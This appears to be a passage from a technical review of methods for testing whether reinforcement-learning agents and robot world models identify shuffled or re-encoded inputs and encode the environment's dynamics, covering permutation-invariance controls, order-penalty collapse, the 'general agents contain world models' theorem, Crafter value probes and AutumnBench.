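In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made almost the same movements. They call this kind of stability "illusory robustness". Moving the target object exposed it. Two of the policies never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and the third failed beyond about 0.4.

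*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests more directly whether policies use language. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the policies still carried out the original task, so their earlier robustness to reworded instructions had come from ignoring the words.

These results suggest pairing every change that should not affect behaviour with one that should. For the cart-pole agent, shuffling the inputs could be paired with reversing the sign of the pole's angular velocity. An agent that uses the angular velocity properly should act the same after the shuffle but differently after the reversal.

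Removing an input can also make it seem less important than it is. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes tests in which parts of the picture were missing from one camera. When the objects were missing from the wrist camera's view, one policy succeeded in 2.7% of trials and another in none, so both clearly needed that information. When most of the robot's own arm was missing from the scene camera's view, the first policy succeeded in 18.7% of trials, but this rose to 63.3% when it also received its joint positions as numbers. Seen alone, the second figure might suggest that the picture of the arm was fairly unimportant, when the joint positions were making up for its loss.

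### Why a constant policy passes every shuffle test

Thakur and Singhal studied the extreme case, in which a policy becomes insensitive to order by giving every agent the same action. In their three-agent landmark task, one network chose all the actions. It received learned codes for each agent's identity and place in the list, so its choices could depend on the agents' order.

Some training runs included a penalty on order error, which is the squared difference between the outputs for unshuffled inputs and the outputs for shuffled inputs after they are put back in the original order. Each row of the table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs.

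| Penalty weight | Return | Order error | Share of actions changed by a shuffle | Share of steps with all actions the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −34.67 ± 4.45 | 0.293 ± 0.355 | 0.498 ± 0.052 | 0.187 ± 0.108 |
| 0.01 | −41.75 ± 6.24 | 0.009 ± 0.006 | 0.196 ± 0.103 | 0.739 ± 0.139 |
| 0.05 | −34.13 ± 17.13 | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.112 ± 0.102 | 0.878 ± 0.117 |
| 0.05, with a bonus for differing outputs | −48.16 ± 20.70 | 0.007 ± 0.004 | 0.150 ± 0.135 | 0.826 ± 0.151 |

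The lighter penalty cut the order error from 0.293 to 0.009, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 0.187 to 0.739. The bonus for differing outputs did little to reverse this.

A short proof explains why the penalty can have this effect. Suppose the network gives every agent the same list of action scores, z, so that f(X) = (z, z, z). After a shuffle P, the output is still (z, z, z), and restoring the original order leaves it unchanged. Therefore

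P⁻¹f(PX) = f(X)

for every shuffle, and the order error is zero. This holds even if z is a constant that has nothing to do with the landmarks. Training can thus reduce the penalty without learning anything about the agents, simply by removing the differences between their outputs.

The published averages don't show how much of the improvement comes from the agents acting alike more often. If a shuffle changes actions only on steps where the agents act differently, the share of actions changed on those steps would be 0.498/0.813, or 0.61, without the penalty and 0.196/0.261, or 0.75, with it. The policy would then be no less sensitive to order on the steps where order could matter. Reporting results separately for steps where the agents act alike and steps where they act differently would settle the question.

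The small number of runs is another reason for caution. Without the penalty, the standard deviation of the order error is larger than its average, so one run may account for most of the error. The rise in identical actions is more reliable because it is large compared with the spread between runs.

With four agents, a penalty weight of 0.01 caused complete collapse, with every agent always choosing the same action. This policy had the best return of the six variants, −28.04. A weight of 0.05 caused the same kind of collapse but gave the worst return, −82.00. Much weaker penalties avoided complete collapse, but no variant combined low sensitivity to order with varied actions. At a weight of 0.0005, a shuffle changed 12.1% of actions, and the agents acted identically on 81.1% of steps. At 0.00025, a shuffle changed 36.9% of actions, and the agents acted identically on 29.3% of steps. Each variant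 had only one training run.

Thakur and Singhal recommend reporting the return together with measures of sensitivity to order and of collapse. The same precaution applies outside multi-agent teams. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) notes that an untrained image classifier may give invariant predictions only because it is insensitive to its input.

A team can cope with reordering even when its members behave differently. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the robots in a team during training and reassigned their identity codes at random, but also gave each robot a label for its job in the task. The resulting model averaged 90.3% success on eight simulated tasks, some of which required robots to do different things. When the robots are reordered, its outputs change order to match, but only approximately. Because the model receives each robot's job as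 an input, its success is not evidence that it can work out roles for itself.

### Recognition by range or average

An agent that distinguishes its channels may do so simply from the range of values each one takes. In Mountain Car, the car's position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, while its velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07. A reading of −0.5 must therefore be the position, and recognising it requires no memory or knowledge of how the car moves.

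Pedersen and Risi's memoryless network did nearly as well as their full model on both of their harder tasks. It averaged −104.8 on Mountain Car and −118.5 on Acrobot, compared with −99.5 and −108.9 for the full model. The standard recurrent network averaged −149.4 and −396.3 when the order changed every episode. An agent can therefore score well on these tasks without working out over time which input is which. Pedersen and Risi suggest that memory should matter more when the values of different inputs overlap.

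Giving all channels the same average and spread is the obvious control, but it could lower an agent's score even if the agent still recognised every channel. An agent that multiplies its readings by learned gains would act on the wrong quantities after this change.

AttentionNeuron offers a way around this, because each reading goes into both the key, which sets the gain, and the value. An experimenter could rescale only the copy that goes into the key. To give channel A the average and spread of channel B, the formula is

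new reading = average_B + spread_B · (reading − average_A) / spread_A

Suppose the cart's position has an average of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2, and the pole's angular velocity has an average of 0 and a spread of 2. Rescaling the position to match the angular velocity's average and spread turns a reading of 0.4 into 0 + 2 · 0.3/0.2, or 3.0. The rescaled channel keeps the position's pattern over time but has the range of the angular velocity. If the agent gives it the gain that normally goes to the angular velocity, the agent recognises channels by range. If the gain stays suitable for the position, the agent must be using something else, such as how the reading changes after each action. A gain that fits neither channel would suggest that the unfamiliar input had disrupted the network.

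Ant partly provides this control without rescaling, since most of its joint readings have the same bounds. Their averages may still differ, for example if one joint usually stays bent.

### Reliance on order-free totals

A memoryless agent might add up its readings and act on the total. To test for this, the experimenter can raise one reading and lower another by the same amount. Changing (0.4, −1.2, 0.5, 0.87, 2.0) to (0.6, −1.2, 0.5, 0.87, 1.8) adds 0.2 to the cart's position and subtracts 0.2 from the pole's angular velocity. Both lists total 2.57, so an agent that uses only the sum must choose the same action for both.

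For Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent, which adds up its readings after multiplying each by a gain, the change in the action would be

0.2 · g_position − 0.2 · g_angular velocity

provided that the gains stay fixed. With gains of 1 and 3, the change is −0.4. The result would therefore measure directly how differently the agent treats the two channels. To hold the gains fixed, the experimenter would again alter only the values and leave the inputs to the keys alone.

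An agent could also use a more complicated total, such as the sum of the squared readings, which this alteration does change. Swapping two readings is a stricter control because it preserves every total that ignores order. Reshuffling also preserves these totals, but it lowers the cart-pole agent's score, so the agent's policy cannot be based only on them.

### Orders left out of training

An ordinary network trained on shuffled inputs might memorise a response to each order. With five channels, an experimenter could train it on 96 of the 120 orders and test it on the other 24, in which the cosine comes first. A network that had learned to identify channels from their behaviour should still perform well on those 24, whereas one that had memorised what to do with each position should fail.

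An agent trained on shuffled inputs may still fail to learn that their order is irrelevant. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three kinds of image classifier on handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright examples of one digit. The classifiers did well on new examples of the rotations they had seen, but much worse on the missing upright digit. Longer training did not help, but more closely spaced angles did. The networks had evidently learned to recognise particular rotated digits without learning that rotation leaves a digit's identity unchanged. Orders of a list have no equivalent of closely spaced angles, so this remedy may not work for shuffling.

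*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) includes a related experiment on shuffled lists. The correct answer depended only on the median, spread and range of the numbers in a list, so their order was irrelevant. With lists of 32 numbers and 100,000 training examples, an unconstrained model was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a model that ignored order by design.

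Other evidence on learned invariance is mixed. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that invariance learned from transformed examples deteriorates even under slight changes in the data. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* reports that such invariance carries over mildly to new data. Perin and Deny also cite theoretical results in which groups of networks become fully equivariant after training on every transformed version of every example. Training on every ordering of Ant's 28 channels is infeasible.

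Kirsch and colleagues controlled for memorised orders by training on one order and testing on others. In another experiment, which gives evidence about learning during the test, an agent moved around a grid containing a heart worth +1 and a trap worth −1. An ordinary recurrent learner went straight for hearts and kept collecting them after the experimenters swapped the rewards. The symmetric learner got almost no reward at first, whether or not the rewards were swapped, and improved as it discovered which object to collect.

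*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) names these patterns. Under "task memorization", a model does well immediately, but only on tasks it has seen. Under "task identification", it improves with experience, but only on tasks very similar to those in training. A general learning algorithm also improves on tasks that are significantly different. For shuffled agents, how the score changes over time after a change of order is therefore more informative than the average score. The symmetric learner has the same average score with and without shuffling because of its design, but its improvement over time had to come from training.

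### Familiar situations

An agent may also succeed by relying on regularities that exist only because of its own behavior. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this "policy confounding". The agent's policy affects which observations it receives, and this can create correlations that disappear once something forces the agent off its usual path.

Tang and Ha's Pong agent may recover badly from a reshuffle because it is bad at recovering from unfamiliar situations in general. To test this, an experimenter could leave the patches in their usual order, move the paddle at random for three steps, and then return control to the agent. If the agent lost as many points as it does after a reshuffle, this explanation would hold, and that drop in score would not be evidence of how the agent identifies patches.

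### Changing the physics or delaying a channel

If an agent identifies a channel by how it responds to actions, disturbing that response, for example by delaying the channel a few steps, should disrupt the identification. But a delay also makes control harder for an agent that has identified the channel correctly. As with rescaling, the experimenter can avoid this in AttentionNeuron by delaying only the copy that goes into the key. The values would stay up to date, so any drop in performance would have to come from a change in the gains.

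Changing the physics, for example by making the cart's motor stronger, has a similar purpose but is harder to interpret. If the score stays steady, the agent may have adapted, or the change may have made little difference in the states the agent visits. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possibility, that the current state already reveals the new physics.

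Their measure, "predictive headroom", is the amount by which knowing the hidden physics θ would improve a prediction of the next state s′ from the current state s and action a:

headroom = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

This is mutual information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the headroom is near zero, working out the physics separately barely improves an agent's one-step predictions.

In one example from Smirnov and colleagues, an agent moves at random around a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it. Over time, the agent tends to end up downwind, so its position is evidence of the wind's direction. They compared the headroom with two reference values that treat all versions of the physics as equally likely. One averages over a fixed set of states and the other over the states the agent visited.

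| Hidden factor | Fixed states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind on a grid | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Chance that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Corner that attracts a moving point | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three cases, but for different reasons. A failed action makes little difference to the next state on average, so there is little to learn. The wind and the attracting corner have large effects, but the agent's state already contains most of the information a predictor needs.

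Moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised the headroom for wind from 0.078 to 0.411, and doing so every two steps raised it to 0.723. For the moving point, resetting the position alone raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, while also setting the velocity to zero raised it to 0.473. Much of the evidence about the attracting corner was evidently in the velocity. These figures come from random actions, and a trained agent would visit different states.

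The same calculation could help with shuffled channels if θ were the channel order. Low headroom would mean that a predictor can get most of what it needs to know about the order from a single observation, as when each channel has its own range. An agent could then perform well without having to identify much about the order over time. Orders that differ only by a symmetry of the dynamics would add nothing to the headroom.

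### Telling a relabelling from a loss of information

All these controls change the input, so interpreting the result requires knowing whether the change removed information. A drop in performance is unavoidable if the agent has less information, but it is a fault if the agent has the same information in a different form. Karim and Chlon propose two tests to distinguish these cases.

The first is equal predictive power. If φ_v is one way of presenting the input, let R(φ_v) be the lowest prediction error possible from that presentation. Let R_inv be the lowest error possible for a predictor that must give the same answer for every presentation. Then

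R_inv ≥ max_v R(φ_v)

A model forced to treat different presentations alike can use only what they all have in common. It therefore cannot predict better than the least informative presentation allows, and it loses the advantage of any more predictive one.

The second test is mutual reconstruction, which checks whether each presentation can be computed from the other. If so, requiring the same answer for both loses nothing in principle. Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary, because the information lost between presentations may be irrelevant to the answer. For example, rewriting an angle of 370 degrees as 10 degrees discards the number of full turns but preserves the direction.

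Both tests have to use everything the predictor receives. Suppose a robot's joint is at 30 degrees and the command is to move it to 45. The command can be written as the target, 45, or as the change, +15. Recovering 45 from +15 requires knowing the current angle. In Karim and Chlon's robot data, reconstruction from the commands alone had an R² of 0.757, where 1 is perfect, and adding the robot's state raised it to 0.996. The two forms also predicted the outcome almost equally well.

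Three other changes did not qualify as relabellings: randomly altering image colours, switching to another camera, and summarising a series of commands in various ways. For instance, one camera supported prediction much better than the other.

By this standard, randomly shuffling the cart-pole channels loses information when the agent has only a single observation, but is close to a relabelling when it has a longer history of observations and actions. Whether an agent should cope with a shuffle therefore depends on how much history it has.

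Action-shuffle, a common check on robot models, instead gives the model the actions from another example. These actions are wrong for the current example, so a model that uses them should fail. In one physics simulation, Karim and Chlon had a model predict a future scene and ranked the true scene among the alternatives by its similarity to the prediction. The true scene's average rank was 172.6 without actions, 31.3 with the correct actions and 173.9 with actions from other examples. This confirms that the model used the actions, but it doesn't show whether the model would give the same prediction if the same actions were written differently.

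### Robot world models and the form of the commands

Karim and Chlon tested that on three sets of robot recordings. A fixed image network turned each camera frame into a latent code. A small second network, the world model, learned to predict the code four seconds ahead from the current code and the commands in between. They trained it on commands written as targets, then tested it on the same commands written as changes. The table gives the average rank of the true future among 384 candidates (1 is best) and the agreement between the two predictions (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

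| Recordings | Rank with targets | Rank with changes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, cabinet task | 6.19 | 61.5 | 0.370 |
| Two-armed robot, coffee task | 3.97 | 53.3 | 0.371 |
| Robot pushing a block | 66.2 | 169.8 | 0.067 |

They also used the cabinet model to choose which of 32 series of commands would lead to a given future. The choice was correct 53.1% of the time with targets and 15.4% with changes, compared with 3.1% by chance. Increasing the training data from 150 to 1,200 examples improved the model's predictions with targets, but the agreement between the two predictions stayed close to 0.37.

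Karim and Chlon acknowledge that testing a model on a form it has never received is a familiar kind of challenge. Their tests add evidence that the unfamiliar form carried the same information. However, the world model receives a code for the image, not the joint angles, so it can convert between the two forms only as far as the image shows the robot's position.

Training on both forms recovered most of the lost performance in the cabinet task. With changes, the rank improved from 61.5 to 5.98 and the share of correct choices rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. But with targets, the share of correct choices fell from 53.1% to 44.3%. The two predictions now agreed well on average, but only at 0.779 in the worst case. Adding a strong penalty for disagreement raised worst-case agreement to 0.995 and brought the share of correct choices to 41.1% for both forms.

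This penalty resembles the one that led to collapse in Thakur and Singhal's teams, but it did not cause collapse here. A world model that always made the same prediction would have an average rank of 192.5, halfway down the list, while this one's was about 5.2.

The block-pushing robot was harder to repair. After training on both forms, the model's predictions two steps ahead had an average agreement of 0.677, and in the worst case they pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.348). Adding the penalty raised these figures to 0.872 and 0.139. However, the full repair worsened the average rank with targets from 66.2 for the original model to 79.2 after training on both forms with the penalty. All these results are averages over three training runs.

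Despite the original failure, the model had learned something about how the robot moves, since it predicted the future well in the cabinet and coffee tasks when the commands came in the familiar form. Its knowledge depended on that form. Similarly, an ordinary cart-pole network may encode a good deal about the pole and still fail when its input channels are swapped.

Success after training on both forms is also limited evidence of understanding, because the model practised both. It may have learned that a change is a target minus the current position, or only two separate sets of responses. Testing it on a third form, left out of training, would help distinguish these possibilities. For example, each command could be written as its difference from the previous command, with the first written as a target. The experimenter would first have to confirm that this form carries the same information.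 A model that had learned only two sets of responses should fail on it, while one that could work out an unfamiliar form from experience should improve as it observed the results of more commands.

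## Recovering the environment's rules from choices and value estimates

Karim and Chlon's world models output predictions, which an experimenter can compare with what happens, but most agents output only actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an experimenter can recover the environment's dynamics, to a known accuracy, from the agent's choices alone. This is the strongest result so far on what can be established from behaviour, but Tang and Ha's agents do not meet its conditions.

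### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns goal-conditioned agents, which choose actions based on a goal as well as their observations. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

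The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must achieve it at least 48% of the time. This requirement doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned.

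The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change over time. The agent must observe the full state, and it must always respond to the same history and goal with the same action.

### What an either-or goal reveals

Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to recover this number from a robot's behaviour. The experimenter offers the robot two bets on the results of five pushes. Before pushing, the robot raises its left arm to bet that the door will open at most k times, or its right arm to bet that it will open more than k times. The robot has to push five times either way and cannot affect how often the door opens, so its choice of arm shows which result is more likely.

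| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Right arm |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | Right arm |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | Right arm |
| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | Right arm |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | Left arm |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches arms at k = 4. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from 4 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5, or 0.7. The exact match is lucky, because the robot would also switch at k = 4 for any other probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

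A higher failure rate makes the switching point less reliable. At k = 3, the worse bet wins 47.2% of the time and the better one 52.8%, so a robot that chose the worse bet would succeed about 11% less often than the best possible robot. A failure rate of 0.04 rules out that choice, but a rate of 0.2 would allow it.

Each push adds two sub-goals (pushing the door and getting the required result), and raising an arm adds one. A bet on m pushes therefore has depth 2m + 1, or 11 for five pushes. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition rule.

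### How accurate the recovered model must be

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the estimate is off by at most √(0.5/9.6), or about 0.23, at a depth of 11. At a depth of 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts, the maximum error is √(0.5/48), or about 0.10. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the maximum error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. An agent that often fails must therefore still encode accurate dynamics if its failure rate stays below a fixed limit under 1 for very long goals.

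The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01 and a depth of 51, the estimate can be off by about 0.02, which is twice the probability. So an agent can be competent at long goals without learning much about unlikely transitions.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the guarantee disappears for agents with only immediate goals. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action for the next step, its choices may put no limit on any single transition probability. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to turn on a light. An agent that always presses the left one makes the best choice whether the light comes on 10% or 90% of the time. Its choice shows that the left button is at least as good as the right one, but not how good either is. The bets on the door avoid this problem because they compare the number of openings with a number the experimenter sets, rather than comparing two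 actions.

The rule of pushing in the direction the pole leans has a similar limitation, although balancing a pole is not an immediate goal in this sense.

### A test on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

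| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agent had more experience. With 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. Most of the error in the bottom right cell therefore probably came from what the agent had learned, not from recovering the rules.

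At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment confirms that choices can reveal a model the agent has. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model develops an implicit one, which is the more surprising part of the theorem.

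### Applying the theorem to shuffled channels

The experimenter states every goal in terms of known states, so the agent must already be able to connect those descriptions to its observations. The experimenter also supplies the labels in the recovered model. For shuffled agents, the wording of the goals therefore determines what the test measures. If the goal is "bring the pole upright" and the channels arrive in an unknown order, reliable success across many such goals would be evidence that the agent can link roles to channels. If the goal is "bring the third number to 1", the agent needs to know how its actions affect that number, but not which quantity the number represents.

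An unknown order also violates the requirement of full observation, because the order is a hidden variable. With five channels, it has 120 possible values. Suppose the first observation is (0.87, 2.0, 0.4, 0.5, −1.2). Only 0.87 and 0.5 have squares that add up to about 1, so they must be the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, in either order. The other three numbers are the cart's position and the two velocities, in any of six arrangements, which leaves 12 possible orders. An agent could rule out more of them by acting and observing the results, but until then it can't determine the state of the cart and pole.

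Counting the order as part of the state would not solve this, because the agent still couldn't observe the order. If the order stays fixed for a whole episode, this approach would also violate the theorem's requirement that every state be reachable from every other, because no action could change the order.

Another problem is that the procedure reads the agent's first action, before a shuffled agent has had any chance to identify its channels. An experimenter could let the agent act freely for a while before setting the goal, but choosing a bet and carrying it out would still test different knowledge. The better bet depends mainly on the physics, which is the same whatever the order of the inputs, while carrying it out requires recognising the state in which each attempt begins.

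*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part. It also covers agents that choose their actions partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half.

This limit exists because an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets. One of the bets always wins, so an agent that carried out its chosen bet properly would win half the time. Its failure rate would be at most one half, but its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but we can still recover it. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's formula allows an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

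Neither theorem applies to Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent, which has a single task and no input for a goal, so the experimenter can't offer it a bet. A single-task policy may reveal little about its environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy without memory or randomness is one of 5²⁰ possibilities, so knowing it provides at most about 46 bits. The dynamics consist of 100 probability distributions, one for each combination of state and action, so the policy provides less than half a bit per distribution on average. A single-task agent may still have a detailed world model, but its success doesn't guarantee one.

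Even when the theorem applies, Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model. The agent need not use the model for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. For example, an enormous table could list the right action for every goal and history. An experimenter could recover the dynamics by looking up which bets the table lists as the right choices, even though it would contain no rule for computing the next state from the current one. The theorem establishes that the information is present, which is only one of the criteria for representation.

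The procedure can also miss knowledge the agent has. An agent might predict the environment well but plan badly, so its choices would not reflect its predictions. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are consistent with a mistaken model, the procedure recovers that model. This could be useful just after a reshuffle. If a goal-conditioned agent still acted on the old channel roles, the experimenter might recover dynamics in which two quantities were swapped.

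### Reading value estimates in Crafter

Some agents provide a second source of evidence that doesn't require setting goals. Algorithms such as PPO train a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

v(s) = E[ R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … | S_t = s ]

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied the critic of an agent trained to play Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 points for each change in health. Naderi and colleagues used a version of the agent from 10 billion steps into training and took their test states from 10,000 further episodes.

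The tests changed only part of a state and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting versions as the game's rules imply. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The diamond test took each state just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions, one for each combination of having or lacking the diamond and the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value. The iron test was the same, except that collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe. The plant test replaced a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, with an unripe one, which it can't.

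| Test | Version that should have the highest value | States in which it did | Share | Expected from random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,330 of 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe | 5,757 of 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant | 1,870 of 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |

Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would raise its estimate whenever a diamond was present, even without a pickaxe. The diamond result rules out a simple correlation between diamonds and reward, but a correlation between reward and the combination of diamond and pickaxe would produce the same ranking. In every test state, the agent was facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory, one action away from a reward. A critic could learn that this combination precedes a reward without encoding how using the pickaxe changes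 the world.

The same explanation could apply to the iron result. The edit is also less precise, because Naderi and colleagues replaced every visible piece of iron with stone, not only the piece in front of the agent. Iron goes into both a pickaxe and a sword, so removing several pieces may lower the value for reasons unrelated to whether the agent can mine the nearest one.

The plant test has the simplest alternative explanation. The test changed only the plant's tile, and ripe plants look different from unripe ones, so the agent could do well by associating the sight of fruit with reward, without knowing how plants ripen. The 99.3% is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than the 95.6% for diamonds, which at least depends on two things together.

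In another experiment, they swapped the agent's inventories between an early and a late moment of the same episode. In 89.1% of episodes, the later inventory lowered the estimated value of both moments. The agent has no memory, so the critic evidently uses the inventory as a shortcut for estimating how many rewards remain. This usually works, since an agent with many tools has already collected most of the rewards, but it can produce values that conflict with the rules of the game. The critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, although the agent needs that pickaxe to collect the stone.

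This shortcut cannot explain the diamond result, because adding a pickaxe to the inventory would tend to lower the value. The shortcut may explain some of the failures in the iron test, where removing the stone pickaxe makes the game look less advanced.

The food and water tests are harder to pass by relying on a single cue. Visible water should be most valuable when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and the critic's estimates followed this pattern in 82.3% of states. The figure for food was 83.2%. These states were recorded five steps before the agent drank or ate, so the estimates also had to reflect a benefit slightly further ahead. An experimenter could test longer predictions by placing a diamond several steps away and comparing the critic's estimates when the path is clear and when lava blocks it.

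Even a perfect value estimate would not be enough to determine the environment's dynamics. A 90% chance of earning 1 point at the next step has a value of 0.90. Because Naderi and colleagues set γ to 0.99, a point that is certain to arrive about ten steps later has almost the same value. An experimenter who reads 0.90 cannot tell which of these futures the critic's estimate reflects, or whether the critic distinguishes them.

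PPO uses the critic's value estimates to adjust the policy during training, but the policy doesn't use them when it chooses actions. A rule that shows up in the value estimates may therefore play no part in the agent's decisions.

### Value estimates with shuffled channels

A similar test could help show whether an agent has identified its input channels. Suppose the pole in the cart-pole task is leaning slightly to the right. The agent should assign this state a higher value if the pole is swinging slowly back towards upright than if it is falling further. An experimenter could reverse the sign of the angular velocity and check whether the value estimate changes as expected.

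An order-independent critic gives the same estimates under a fixed shuffle, so the informative comparison would be between channels. The critic should respond as the physics requires to a change in the channel carrying angular velocity, but not to the same numerical change in the channel carrying the cart's position.

Reshuffling the inputs would test this more strictly. If the agent's memories encode channel roles, the critic should treat the channel that used to carry the angular velocity as if it still did for a few steps after the reshuffle. The correct ranking should return as the agent identifies the new arrangement, and the delay would measure how long that takes.

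An agent with a memory may treat a sudden change in one reading as noise or a reshuffle, so the experimenter would need to alter several steps of history consistently. Estimating value is also difficult for Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent, because it learned by evolution, which doesn't train a critic. The experimenter would have to train a separate network to estimate value from the agent's internal activations, and that network might learn relationships the agent doesn't use.

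### Asking about the environment as a whole

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test knowledge of the dynamics more directly. Their method, WorldTest, has two phases. The agent first explores an environment without rewards, and can reset it any number of times. It then gets an explicit task in a modified version of the environment. The agent has advance information about the type of task but not the details, so it has to learn how the environment works in general.

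Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each world has three tasks, making 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the correct content for the final frame from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes during the test, and the agent must report when.
- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

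Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and several language models. Humans scored 90.2%, while OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models in the main comparison, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 39.9%. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may have changed.

About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human figure, to represent an engaged participant. Each model had only one attempt.

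Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on masked frames and 19.8% on change detection. Random guessing would score about 17% on masked frames. In planning, an agent acting at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, so reaching a goal is not always evidence of a world model.

An agent with an accurate model of its environment can still score low. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with direct access to the program that runs each world, and it scored below the human figure on all three types of task. It could simulate the rules exactly, but it searched for plans only to a limited depth and looked for rule changes by acting at random. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent explores and reasons, as well as how well it predicts.

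The difference in exploration is relevant to shuffled agents, which have to identify their channels by acting. People used about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting to see what would happen. Resets and waiting together made up less than 7% for every model in the main comparison. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, a sensible way to check whether a result is reliable.

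Tang and Ha's agents could not take these tests without modification, because they cannot receive questions and their only output is their usual action. For an agent that could, change detection would adapt well to shuffled channels. The experimenter could either reshuffle the channels or alter the physics, then ask the agent which had happened. Either change would make the agent's predictions fail at first. After a reshuffle, the old dynamics would fit again under some new assignment of roles to channels, which is generally not true after a change in the physics. To tell the two apart reliably in channel orders and physical conditions left out of its training, an agent would have to separate what it had learned about its channels from what it had learned about the cart and pole.

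## Probing and altering internal states

Besides observing an agent's outputs, such as its choices and value estimates, an experimenter with access to the network can record its internal states, train a probe on them, or change them and see what the agent does. Tang and Ha did some recording and probing. They didn't set out to alter internal states, but their reshuffling test is equivalent to doing so.

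### The regression on the latent code

Tang and Ha ran the cart-pole agent with shuffled inputs and recorded its 16-entry latent code. They then fitted linear regressions to recover each of the five readings, in their usual order, from this code. R² measures the fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| Cart's position | 0.354 |
| Cart's velocity | 0.620 |
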